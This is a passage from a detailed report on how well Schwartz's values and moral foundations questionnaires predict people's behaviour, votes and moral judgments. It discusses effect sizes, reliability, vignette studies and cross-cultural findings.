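Caring for people close to oneself, one of the two halves of benevolence, did not correlate above 0.15 with any of the 209 acts. It correlated at 0.04 with volunteering and −0.01 with giving to charity. The correlations are low partly because the inventory has few acts that involve looking after friends or family, and because charity mostly benefits strangers.

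When the researchers combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value, the average correlation rose to 0.32. This figure is too high, because they picked the acts and measured the result in the same data. Even if a value were unrelated to all 209 acts, its ten strongest correlations in a sample of 703 would average about 0.09 by chance. Combining ten such acts would give a correlation of about 0.28 if the acts were unrelated to one another. Everyday acts do overlap, which lowers that number. Tradition's correlation of 0.45 is well above it, but much of the apparent gain from combining acts could be luck for benevolence, whose two halves reached 0.31 and 0.32.

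### Behaviour as it happens and single choices

Because reports about a whole year depend on memory, Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week in their second study. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them at the time. They described 9,416 acts, about 25 each, and the researchers found meaningful links between activities and values.

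However, participants rated what mattered to them at that moment, just after describing the act themselves. The study therefore shows which values people connect with which activities, but it doesn't show that an earlier PVQ score would predict what someone does at a given moment.

The points task in the Cardiff study gives some evidence of how well values predict choices. Each student chose nine times between three ways of dividing points with a stranger, and the researchers classed those who split the points evenly at least six times as prosocial. Of the nineteen values, concern for equality and justice was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.24. Caring for people close to oneself correlated at only 0.06, as one might expect when the other player is a stranger.

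A correlation of 0.24 between concern for equality and being prosocial would hardly ever change the prediction of whether a student is prosocial or selfish. Of the 236 students, 189 were prosocial, so guessing "prosocial" for everyone is right 80% of the time. Under a linear prediction, a student whose concern for equality was two standard deviations below average would still have about a 61% chance of being prosocial. "Selfish" would become the better guess only for students more than three standard deviations below average.

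Rare acts are even harder to predict. In Duisburg, 33 of the 1,810 participants reported a violent offence at age 22, and 25 did at age 24. Violence had a latent correlation of −0.31 with universalism and 0.30 with stimulation. These correlations are sizeable for behaviour and could help to identify groups at higher risk. But predicting that nobody would be violent is right for about 97% of people, and a value score will rarely identify anyone who is more likely than not to be violent.

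### The wave around the circle

Schwartz's theory also makes a prediction about the pattern of the correlations. If neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, an outcome that one value favours should correlate a little less with the values next to it and negatively with those on the far side. Plotted in order around the circle, the correlations should rise and fall in a single wave:

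correlation = average + height × cos(distance from the peak)

Here, distance is the angle between a value and the point on the circle that most favours the outcome.

The table lists the values in their order around Schwartz's circle and shows how they relate to two outcomes. The first is how often people in the Polish study got drunk, controlling for age and gender. The second is how far people in the Duisburg study regarded violence as harmless, for which the table gives latent correlations. Seddig and Davidov had to merge tradition and conformity in the Duisburg study because the answers did not distinguish between them.

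| Value | Getting drunk | Regarding violence as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.04 (thought), 0.08 (action) | −0.14 |
| Stimulation | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Achievement | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Power | 0.14 (dominance), 0.19 (resources) | 0.23 |
| Security | −0.08 (personal), −0.11 (societal) | −0.27 |
| Conformity | −0.19 (rules), −0.17 (interpersonal) | −0.27 (merged) |
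| Tradition | −0.11 | −0.27 (merged) |
| Benevolence | −0.05 (caring), −0.14 (dependability) | −0.27 |
| Universalism | −0.04 (nature), −0.16 (concern), −0.02 (tolerance) | −0.45 |

The correlations between values and getting drunk follow the wave closely. They peak at hedonism, turn negative at security, reach their lowest point at conformity to rules and then rise unevenly towards zero. Face, which lies between power and security, has a correlation of 0.00, where the curve should cross zero.

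Approval of violence does not fit a single wave because its curve has two peaks, at stimulation and power, with almost nothing at hedonism and achievement in between. Its lowest point is at universalism, only two steps from the higher peak, whereas a single wave would put it on the opposite side of the circle. Seddig and Davidov suggest two peaks appear because people may approve of violence for the thrill or for the dominance, and either motive is enough on its own.

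Voting falls in between. On the general left-right rating, the slopes have the expected signs, but the slope for universalism (−0.27) is more than twice the size of those for power, security, conformity and tradition, which are all between 0.08 and 0.12.

Correlations can form a perfect wave and still be too weak for useful predictions, because the theory sets no minimum for the wave's height. If the average were zero and the height 0.05, every correlation could have the expected sign, but the most predictive value would explain only a quarter of 1% of the differences between people. The Dutch political correlations are also weak. All five have the expected sign, but none explains more than 5% of the differences. Researchers who report that values relate to an outcome "as the theory predicts" are often describing the wave's shape, so readers also need its height to judge how well values predict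 the outcome.

### Ten values or nineteen

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen expect the refined theory to predict politics better than the ten values they used, since it separates concern for nature from tolerance. Such a split should help when one part of a value predicts a behaviour much better than the other parts do. In the Cardiff data, environmental behaviour correlated at 0.48 with valuing nature but at only 0.22 with each of the other two parts of universalism. If the three parts correlated at 0.4 with one another, averaging them into one universalism score would reduce the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.40, and the variance explained from 23% to 16%.

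The split does not improve the prediction of helping others. The three parts correlated with helping at 0.29, 0.20 and 0.21, and under the same assumption their average would correlate at 0.30, about as well as the best of them. Nineteen values are therefore better when the outcome falls within one of the finer divisions. In another example from the Polish data, buying books correlated at 0.32 with self-direction of thought but only 0.06 with self-direction of action, a difference that an average would hide.

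In such cases, though, one well-chosen score may provide most of the benefit. Valuing nature explains 23% of the variance in environmental behaviour by itself, the same as the adjusted figure for all nineteen values together. Someone who knew the question would be about the environment could have asked the three items about nature and skipped the other 54. A general profile is meant for any question, and its extra scores add noise as well as detail.

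### What values add to other descriptions

If developers already know a user's age and gender, learning the user's values adds less than the raw correlations suggest. In the Polish study, the average correlation with the ten selected acts was 0.37 before controlling for age and gender and 0.32 afterwards, so the variance explained fell from about 14% to 10%. The voting figures already control for age and gender, but Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen did not control for religion, class or party loyalty. Doing so would probably reduce the 8% attributed to values.

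Personality traits overlap only modestly with values. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, finds consistent links between Schwartz's values and the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality research uses. The links are generally not large, and the meta-analysis treats values and traits as distinct. In the Dutch panel, for instance, agreeableness correlated at 0.22 with both universalism and benevolence. Values could therefore add useful information to a personality profile, but low overlap doesn't show that they do, because what they add might be mostly noise.

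Traits seem to predict everyday behaviour at least as well as values do. Skimina and colleagues cite an earlier study by Elleman and colleagues that related the Big Five to 200 acts from the same kind of inventory. Each trait's ten strongest correlations averaged between 0.18 for emotional stability and 0.36 for extraversion. The equivalent averages for the nineteen values run from about 0.11 for the caring half of benevolence to 0.27 for tradition. The comparison is loose because the trait study did not remove the effects of age and gender.

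Someone who calls themselves left-wing has already told a developer a lot about how they vote, and universalism may be one of the reasons they chose the label. But values and political identity correlated only weakly in the Dutch panel, so they are not interchangeable. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen also warn against using self-placement as a substitute for the vote, because many people's political opinions don't fit together in the way the labels suggest.

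Seddig and Davidov tested values alongside a more specific predictor, a person's attitude to violence. They modelled each value separately, and the attitude predicted violent behaviour in every model. Power and stimulation had no significant direct effect once the attitude was included, so for those values the attitude would be enough. Security still had a direct effect of −0.26, about as large as the attitude's effect of 0.22 in the same model. A general value can therefore improve predictions even when a specific attitude is included, although these estimates are uncertain because so few participants were violent.

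### Overlapping questions and broad motives

Some of the correlations may be too high because the value and behaviour questionnaires ask nearly the same thing. To measure behaviour that expresses stimulation, Schwartz and Butenko asked how often people do risky things "for the thrill of it". Another item asks about buying luxury clothes "so that other people will notice". These items include the motive, so a value score would be expected to predict the answers. The same person also fills in both questionnaires, and people who like to think of themselves as generous may exaggerate both how much they value helping and how often they do it.

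Several studies avoid at least part of this overlap. In the voting research, outside experts rated the parties, and respondents only had to name the party. Skimina and colleagues measured values and everyday acts about two weeks apart, using an inventory of acts written without values in mind. Seddig and Davidov review research on Israeli adolescents in which peers identified who was aggressive. Aggression still correlated positively with self-enhancement and openness to change, and negatively with self-transcendence and conservation. So overlap can't account for the whole relationship, but the studies with less of it tend to report small effects. Values explained 1% to 8% of the variance in votes and correlated weakly with most everyday acts.

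Schwartz's defenders can reply that the theory itself implies small effects. A vote, for example, also depends on party loyalty and on how familiar and attractive the candidate is, and no broad motive could override all of these every time. Correlations may also hide some of the influence of values. Skimina and colleagues describe "value-ambivalent" acts, which some people do for one value and others for the opposite one. If some people volunteer to help others and some to advance their careers, the two effects could cancel out, so that volunteering correlates with neither benevolence nor achievement even though values motivated every volunteer.

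A correlation near zero does not prove that values play no part in an act, since benevolence may lead one person to volunteer and achievement may lead another. But a developer who has only people's value scores still cannot tell who will volunteer.

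## How well moral foundations predict moral judgments

Moral foundations should predict moral judgments more easily than Schwartz's values do, because they are only about right and wrong. Researchers have used scores from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to predict people's political ideology, their positions on disputed issues such as abortion, and how wrong they find a particular act. A score that predicts one of these well may not predict the others. For example, someone's loyalty score could be a good predictor of whether they call themselves conservative but a poor predictor of whether they would condemn a man who leaves the family business for its main competitor.

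### Political ideology

Liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and added data from 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). They found the same basic differences, but the size of the effects varied between samples, and the effects in the website data looked inflated compared with those in the independent samples. Kivikangas and colleagues link this inflation partly to the visitors' interest in politics and suspect that self-selection played a role.

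The inflation may be large. Haidt (2016), in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, gives correlations with political orientation for 28,596 people, mostly Americans, from his group's 2008 data. The table compares these with correlations from two other samples. The first is 416 American adults aged 18 to 40, recruited to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. They answered the MFQ and rated the moral foundations vignettes, short descriptions of concrete acts, each written to violate one foundation. The second is a Dutch sample that rated translated vignettes, reported in *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database* (Hopp, Jargow and colleagues, 2024). A positive number means that people further to the right scored higher or judged the acts more harshly.

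| Foundation | MFQ, 28,596 people (2008 data) | MFQ, 416 American adults | Vignettes, same 416 adults | Vignettes, Dutch raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.29 | −0.16 | −0.05 (emotional harm), −0.20 (physical harm) | Not significant |
| Fairness | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

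A single foundation explains, on average, about 21% of the differences in ideology in the 2008 data and about 4% among the 416 adults.

Kivikangas and colleagues found that the link also differs between countries, between Black and White respondents, and between social and economic conservatism. Castilla-Estévez points out in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* that their samples were mainly American, which leaves the effect of culture uncertain.

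Liberals among the 416 adults scored higher on the MFQ's fairness scale than conservatives but judged unfair acts no more harshly. In the Netherlands, people on the right judged them more harshly. Hopp and colleagues suggest that people read the MFQ's fairness items as questions about equality, which progressives favour. The vignettes are mostly about cheating and free riding, which violate proportionality. A developer can't tell from the MFQ's fairness score which of the two a person cares about, but the MFQ-2 of Atari and colleagues has a separate scale for each.

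The Dutch result may also partly reflect general strictness or a habit of using the upper end of the scale. The vignettes include some odd but harmless acts, such as wearing a large sun hat indoors, and right-leaning participants rated these as more wrong too (0.21). Each participant rated only five vignettes, so the Dutch correlations are noisier than they would be if each participant's ratings were averaged over many vignettes.

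Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, suspected that MFQ scores partly reflect feelings about the groups that the items bring to mind. One loyalty item concerns love for one's country, for example, whereas an item about love for one's labour union might have made liberals look more loyal than conservatives. To test this, they randomly assigned 542 Americans to the original questionnaire or to a version in which every item concerned liberals, conservatives or middle-class people.

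On items about fairness to liberals, scores were 0.23 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. On items about fairness to conservatives, the difference per step was 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For care, the choice of group made no significant difference. Conservatives still scored higher on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) when the items were about the middle class, so some of the ideological difference does not depend on naming a political group. But liberals and conservatives both endorsed the foundations more strongly when the items were about their own group. A high loyalty score may therefore poorly predict how someone judges disloyalty to a group they dislike.

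### Positions on disputed issues

Koleva and colleagues, including Graham and Haidt, reported in 2012 that foundation scores predicted Americans' positions on issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage, even after controlling for ideology, religious attendance, age and gender. Sanctity was generally the best predictor. The researchers recruited participants through YourMorals.org, so the effects may be smaller in the general population.

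How much a foundation score adds to ideology depends on how closely the two are related. For one score, the gain is:

gain in R² = (a − b × c)² ÷ (1 − c²)

Here, a is the correlation between the score and the position, b the correlation between ideology and the position, and c the correlation between the score and ideology. Suppose sanctity and ideology each correlate at 0.50 with opposing abortion, so that either one alone explains 25% of the differences between people. If sanctity and ideology correlate at 0.54, as in Haidt's data, adding sanctity to ideology explains about 7 percentage points more. If they correlate at 0.21, as among the 416 adults, it explains about 16 points more. The same questionnaire can therefore be much more useful in a population whose morals and politics are less correlated. Accounting for religion as well would probably reduce the gain from sanctity further,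 since religious people tend to value sanctity more.

On some issues, both sides appeal to the same foundation. Haidt argues that affirmative action is a poor example of a clash between foundations because the two sides mostly have different conceptions of fairness. If so, knowing that someone cares a great deal about fairness would not help predict which side they take. Voelkel and Brandt cite a study of the Keystone XL oil pipeline in which the usual pattern was reversed, with liberals defending the sanctity of the earth and conservatives appealing to fairness. A model trained on abortion and same-sex marriage would associate sanctity with the conservative side.

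### Concrete acts

The vignettes test whether the scores predict judgments of particular acts. Each is one sentence beginning "You see" and describes an act, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam or a coach celebrating with the opposing team after it has won. About 30 people rated how wrong each act was and chose the main reason it was wrong. The final set contains the 132 vignettes for which at least 60% of people chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. The friend's lie to the manager might well have been excluded, since it sets loyalty against honesty. The vignettes are a favourable test for the MFQ because most people agree on which foundation is at stake.

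The 416 adults rated all 132 acts from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and filled in the MFQ before or after the rating task. The researchers combined the ratings into seven scores, each much like an average, and predicted each one from all five MFQ scores.

A smaller study, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, provides correlations between individual foundations and the matching vignettes. Hopp, Youk and colleagues mainly studied brain activity during moral judgment, but they also compared MFQ scores with average vignette ratings for 64 young adults at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The table gives the variance explained in each study.

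| Vignettes | All five MFQ scores, 416 adults | Matching MFQ score only, 64 young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Care: emotional harm | 30% | 10% |
| Care: physical harm | 30% | 22% |
| Fairness | 17% | 14% |
| Liberty | 20% | No matching score |
| Loyalty | 34% | 16% |
| Authority | 33% | 18% |
| Sanctity | 38% | 12% |

On average, all five scores together explain about 29% of the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 16%. The matching score alone explains about 15%, which reduces it by about 8%. The underlying correlations in the smaller study range from 0.31 to 0.47, but they are imprecise because the study had only 64 people. The correlation for loyalty, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.59.

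These are good results by the standards of this field, and the scores predict the ratings much better than political ideology does. Among the 416 adults, ideology explained at most 5% of the differences in any of the seven sets of ratings. Even if the MFQ scores already captured everything ideology could predict, adding them to ideology would explain at least 17 more percentage points of the differences for fairness and 33 more for sanctity. Most of what the foundations contribute here is therefore separate from what a left-right measure would capture.

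A tendency to give high ratings to everything probably explains only part of these correlations. In the Santa Barbara data, people with high loyalty, authority or sanctity scores were slightly more lenient about physical harm (correlations of −0.12 to −0.19). If that tendency were the only cause, these correlations would have been positive.

The MFQ also predicted the same vignette ratings better than the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which measures the same five foundations by asking how much money people would want for doing something like kicking a dog in the head. The Sacredness Scale explained only 3% to 15% of the differences in those ratings and corresponded only weakly to the MFQ, so how well the foundations predict judgments depends heavily on how researchers measure them.

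The MFQ results exclude 94 of the 510 people recruited because they failed attention checks, for instance by saying that being good at maths was very relevant to morality. Ideology and party preference correlated at 0.62 among those who passed the checks but only 0.21 among those who failed. If nearly a fifth of an AI system's users filled in a questionnaire this carelessly, their profiles would be much less useful.

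### Predicting one vignette

All of these percentages refer to many acts combined, and predictions for a single act are weaker. Each vignette has a loading, which is roughly its correlation with what the whole set has in common. If the MFQ scores predict only this common part, then:

R² for one vignette ≈ R² for the combined score × loading²

For loyalty, the five MFQ scores explain 34% of the combined score. The 16 loyalty vignettes have an average loading of 0.57, and applying the formula to each gives an average of about 11%. The figure is about 20% for a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, and about 4% for a man who secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. Perhaps people's judgments of the man depend more on their views on marriage or honesty than on how much they value loyalty.

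An R² of 11% means that the five scores reduce the typical error in predicting a person's rating of one act by only about 6%. Some of the unexplained variation is noise. If vignette ratings are about as repeatable as ratings of sacrificial dilemmas, which had a retest correlation of 0.66, the scores explain about 17% of the stable differences between people. So even when an act clearly concerns loyalty, MFQ scores leave most of the stable differences in people's opinions of it unexplained.

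### Reliability

In Haidt's data, Cronbach's alpha for the standard 30-item MFQ averages 0.74, ranging from 0.69 for fairness to 0.85 for sanctity. Shortening the questionnaire to 20 items lowers the average to 0.71. A ten-item version, with two items per foundation, reaches only 0.53, and its average correlation with ideology falls from 0.45 to 0.29. Haidt's group does not endorse any form shorter than 20 items. *Moral Foundations' Methodological Foundations* examined 539 works that used the MFQ and found that only 61% of the studies reported alpha, so readers of the rest cannot judge how reliable the scores were.

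Measurement error accounts for some of the MFQ's weakness as a predictor. The loyalty scale correlated at 0.40 with the average loyalty vignette in Santa Barbara. If its reliability there was 0.70, as in Haidt's data, a perfectly reliable version would correlate at about 0.48. That would raise the variance explained from 16% to 23%, which still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

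A high alpha can also be misleading. Haidt says that some people rate nearly all of the MFQ's relevance items highly, whatever the foundation. In a nationally representative American sample, alpha was 0.89 for all the relevance items together but 0.70 for the agree-or-disagree statements. With ten items of each kind, this implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between relevance items and 0.19 between statements. Two relevance items about loyalty can therefore seem to measure loyalty consistently when much of their correlation comes from some people's tendency to rate all relevance items highly.

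### Five scores or two

Critics also question whether people's answers divide into five foundations, although the questionnaire's developers reported that model comparisons supported five. A simpler description would use only two scores, one for care and fairness and one for the binding foundations.

Models with more factors fit the vignette ratings better. In the study that introduced the vignettes, RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which lower is better, was 0.059 with two factors, 0.051 with six (the five foundations plus liberty) and 0.047 with eight. The eight-factor model splits care into emotional harm, physical harm to people and harm to animals. Only coercion within families, such as a father forcing his son to take over the family restaurant, clearly belonged to the liberty factor, while coercion by bosses and teachers did not.

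A model can fit better without making each score a better predictor. In the Santa Barbara data, scores for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) had an average correlation of 0.39 with judgments of their own vignettes and 0.38 with judgments of the other two foundations' vignettes. Authority scores were the best predictor of how harshly people judged sanctity violations (0.45, compared with 0.35 for sanctity scores). Fairness scores predicted judgments of emotional harm better than care scores did. For these 64 people, two broad scores would have predicted moral judgments nearly as well as five.

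The larger American sample gives more support to separate scores. When the researchers entered all five scores together, the score for the foundation in the vignette always had the largest coefficient. For loyalty vignettes, the loyalty score had a coefficient of 0.41, compared with 0.10 for authority and 0.05 for sanctity. Authority was less distinct, since its own score had a coefficient of 0.24 for authority vignettes and loyalty had 0.22. These results deserve more weight because the sample was more than six times as large. They suggest that merging the binding foundations would lose useful information, at least about loyalty and sanctity.

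### Other countries

The vignettes have worked fairly well in other countries. A Portuguese version tested with 494 Brazilians had a factor structure similar to the original's, and Dutch raters chose the intended foundation more often than any other option for 97% of the vignettes.

In one of the exceptions, a teaching assistant talks back to the teacher in front of the class, and 8% of the American raters and 73% of the Dutch said this was not morally wrong. In another, a swimmer cheers as a foreign rival beats a teammate to the gold medal, and 27% of the Americans and 57% of the Dutch said this was not wrong. The groups were small, with about 30 American raters and between 14 and 30 Dutch raters for each vignette. Still, a model trained on American data to predict judgments from authority scores would probably overestimate Dutch disapproval of the teaching assistant.

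The questionnaire itself has worked less well abroad, and weak correlations between items for the same foundation were one reason for developing the MFQ-2. The MFQ-2 has a similar structure in many countries, but that doesn't show that it predicts individual judgments there. The Dutch and Brazilian vignette studies don't settle this either, because a similar factor structure describes how the ratings relate to one another, not how well MFQ scores predict them.

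### Stability and the direction of cause

If moral foundations shape people's politics, a person's scores should be fairly stable, and large changes in them should tend to bring changes in political attitudes. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this with Australian twins who answered questions about the foundations around 2008 and again around 2010. Individuals' scores varied substantially over time, and these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. The researchers also compared twins and found little evidence that the foundations are heritable.

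Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal, replied that the first round of the study had barely measured the foundations. It used the ten-item version, and his group had dropped three of those items as some of the worst in its original pool. The researchers measured ideology with 23 items. Haidt argues that they could not fairly compare how much the two had changed when they measured one so much more precisely than the other.

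Reliability was 0.53 for the ten-item version and 0.71 for the 20-item version used in the second round. Even if no twin's foundations had changed, measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation between the two rounds to about 0.61, so the scores would have appeared to shift considerably.

Smith and colleagues defended their two-item scales by showing that, in another dataset, they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-item scales. But each four-item scale contained the same two items. Haidt averaged two columns of random digits and found that the result correlated at 0.74 with the average of those two columns and two more, so even meaningless items would produce correlations near the low end of the reported range.

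Haidt's criticism of the measurement is convincing, and other data support greater stability. Answers to single MFQ statements correlated at about 0.7 over two and a half years in the data Rehren analysed. But his criticism only weakens the evidence for instability. It doesn't show that changes in foundations lead to changes in politics. Haidt also argues that small changes in foundations need not change someone's politics, because ideology is a social identity that people don't readily give up. Someone might become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country without changing party. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since only large changes in a person's foundations would count as evidence.

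Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith later analyzed data from people surveyed more than once and found that ideology predicted later foundation scores rather than the reverse. Unequal measurement could bias this comparison too, because earlier ideology will tend to look like the stronger influence if researchers measure it more accurately than foundations. Voelkel and Brandt's experiment avoids this problem because they assigned the versions of the questionnaire at random. It shows that political loyalties can affect answers about fairness and the binding foundations, but it doesn't show that politics created people's moral concerns.

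A developer can use moral foundation scores without knowing why they correlate with judgments. If a religious upbringing had shaped both a person's sanctity score and their disapproval of a drunk woman kissing strangers on a bus, the score would still help predict the disapproval. The cause matters more when people change. For example, if people adjust their answers about loyalty and authority to fit their politics, a profile collected before someone switches parties may not describe them afterwards.

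## From general priorities to particular cases

A value score measures how much a value matters to someone in general. To judge a particular case, that person also has to decide which values the case involves, what each requires there, and which takes priority if they conflict. A typology leaves these decisions out, so two people with identical scores can still reach opposite verdicts.

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same scores on all ten Schwartz values, with benevolence first. Both hear about the friend who told the manager that his colleague was in a meeting. Ben sees only a favour between friends. Ana also thinks of the teammates who have to finish the colleague's work, so for her the case involves fairness too. Even if both thought only of benevolence, they could disagree about what it requires. Ben might believe that looking after a friend means covering for him, while Ana might believe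 it means telling him to stop before he loses his job. Or they might both see a conflict within benevolence, between loyalty and honesty, and settle it in opposite ways.

A value profile is most useful for predicting which value a person will prioritize when values conflict. Even then, it helps only if the person's general ranking also holds in that particular case.

### Different examples of the same value

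The psychologist Gregory Maio describes values at three levels: the system that connects them, the importance a person attaches to each one, and the concrete situations and actions the person links to it, which psychologists call instantiations. Questionnaires such as the PVQ measure importance and show how values relate to one another, but they don't collect instantiations.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value matters, who is involved and what those people do. The study covered 23 values from Schwartz's list, with roughly 25 to 45 people per value in each country.

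People rarely gave the same examples of a value, which suggests that they lacked a common picture of what it involves. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the UK came from at least half of the people asked about the value, and together they covered 11 of the 23 values. For honesty, the one shared example was relationships, which 21 of 36 British participants mentioned. No example of loyalty, freedom or social justice reached half in any country. The threshold is demanding, since each person listed only a handful of situations. No example reached it in India, but the researchers also found many of the Indian answers, written in English, hard to interpret.

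In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and the UK saw examples such as recycling and chose which of six values each one promoted. For 94 of 138 examples in Brazil and 110 of 137 in the UK, students chose the intended value clearly more often than any other. Students often recognised examples that few people in their own country had offered. People therefore seem to share much of a value's abstract meaning, and differ more in which examples of it they think of.

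A few examples did divide the countries. Most Brazilians (84%) linked travelling to pleasure, while most British students (75%) linked it to freedom. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" meant self-discipline to 84% of Brazilians and freedom to 83% of the British. Schwartz's theory places self-discipline and freedom on opposite sides of the circle.

These differences matter because in real cases people have to notice for themselves which values are relevant. Ben might never think of the lie as unfair to the rest of the team, but agree that it was if someone suggested it. People can also give a value the same importance and apply it differently. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In Turkey, valuing equality and supporting gender equality were slightly negatively related,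 so a high equality score would be a poor guide to someone's views on women's rights there.

### Abstract principles and concrete acts

People may also disagree more about general principles than about actual conduct. Two political scientists at University College London tested this with 74 of the moral foundations vignettes. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of them to 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the United States. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Respondents chose the worse act or said the two were about the same. Each person saw six pairs, and the two surveys produced about 23,500 usable comparisons.

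The researchers analysed the answers with a Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. An act gets a high severity score if people often call it worse than other acts, especially other severe ones. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, which the full model handles with extra thresholds, the formula is:

log-odds that people call act A worse than act B = severity of A − severity of B

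If A's severity is one point higher, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so about 73% of people who see a difference will pick A.

In the model, each act's severity is the average for its foundation plus a deviation specific to that act. Foundations explained 38% of the variation in severity between acts in the UK and 31% in the US. These percentages describe how people in general judge different acts, not how people differ from one another. Knowing only that an act violates loyalty rather than care helps predict how bad people will find it, but leaves about two thirds of the variation between acts unexplained.

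In April 2023, the researchers repeated the design with the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. From pairs of general considerations or statements, 2,321 Americans picked the consideration more relevant to their moral thinking or the statement they agreed with more. The table shows how closely the rankings of people on the left correlated with those of people on the right in each version.

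| Groups compared | Concrete acts, UK | Concrete acts, US | MFQ items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Opposing voters differed just as little in their judgments of concrete acts. Trump and Biden voters' rankings of the acts correlated at 0.95. Among British people, the correlation between those who had voted to leave the European Union and those who had voted to remain was 0.98.

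The questionnaire items produced the familiar pattern, in which liberals mainly chose care and fairness and conservatives gave all five foundations similar weight. When judging concrete acts, both groups considered violations of care, fairness and sanctity worse on average than violations of loyalty or authority. Conservatives put slightly more weight on loyalty than liberals did, but they still judged disloyal acts much less wrong than cruel ones.

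In the London researchers' paired comparisons, liberals and conservatives did not differ in how they judged sanctity violations, but among the 416 American adults who rated the vignettes one at a time, conservatives judged them more harshly. The researchers attribute such discrepancies largely to differences in the samples and the task. Their samples were larger and nationally representative, and comparing pairs removes the effect of general strictness, because even someone who condemns everything has to choose which act is worse.

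The gap between 0.91 and 0.37 may exaggerate how much more people disagree in the abstract. Respondents saw far larger differences in severity between the acts than in importance between the questionnaire items, and a wider spread raises a correlation. Even if left and right disagreed by the same absolute amount in both versions, the correlations could still be 0.91 and 0.37 if the differences that both sides recognised were about four times as large for the acts. The questionnaire figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.68. But spread cannot be the whole explanation, because liberals and conservatives also differed less over concrete acts on every foundation except loyalty.

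### What the agreement leaves open

The vignettes avoid overtly political content, which may hide some disagreement. The researchers consider leaving out politics an advantage because, if they had asked about abortion, they would probably have found a sharp divide but couldn't have told whether it came from different moral intuitions or from people adopting their own side's position. This is a good reason when testing moral foundations theory, which treats intuitions as a source of political views. Leaving out politics is less helpful for predicting judgments, because people do disagree about abortion, and their politics may predict their position well whatever the cause.

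Agreement between group averages also doesn't show that individuals agree. Suppose 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives think that leaving the dog in the rain was worse than lying about days off, and the rest think the opposite. The group averages are identical, but two people picked at random will disagree 48% of the time. Each respondent made only six comparisons, far too few to estimate an individual ranking of 74 acts.

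The experiments are therefore evidence against using ideology to predict judgments of everyday wrongs. They don't show that a person's own moral foundation scores would also predict these judgments poorly, since different people answered the two versions. Among the 416 adults, those scores predicted average vignette ratings much better than ideology did.

### Judgments of public figures

People can agree about which values someone served and still disagree about whether that made the person good. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, studied the two questions separately, using 40 figures from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people of the twentieth century. They had 100 social science professors rate how much each figure had promoted or undermined each moral foundation. A separate group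 of 177 professors and, in a later study, 222 people recruited online rated how moral each figure was.

Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about what the figures had stood for. The researchers estimated how raters at the two ends of the political scale would answer, and the correlations between the two sets of estimates ranged from 0.84 for fairness to 0.98 for authority. On a scale from −2 to 2, strong liberals would give Ronald Reagan 1.45 for promoting authority, and strong conservatives would give him 1.51. But they differed sharply over whether Reagan was a moral person.

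The next table shows how promoting each foundation related to the professors' moral ratings. A positive number means the professors rated figures who promoted that foundation as more moral.

| Foundation promoted | Strong liberals | Strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Loyalty | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Authority | −0.71 | 0.21 (not significant) |
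| Purity | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Liberals and conservatives both admired figures who promoted care, fairness and purity. They differed most over authority, as did the people recruited online. However, figures who promoted authority also tended to undermine care (a correlation of −0.56) and fairness (−0.71), so liberals may have objected to that rather than to authority itself. The result for loyalty is hard to interpret because raters thought nearly all the figures had promoted it.

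Overall, the moral ratings of strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at 0.35 among the professors and 0.76 among the online raters. The professors' correlation may be lower partly because Frimer and colleagues sought them at the most liberal and most conservative colleges in the country. Reagan was unusually divisive. Professors rated him 0.65 points more moral for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, compared with an average difference of 0.23 points, in either direction, across all 40 figures.

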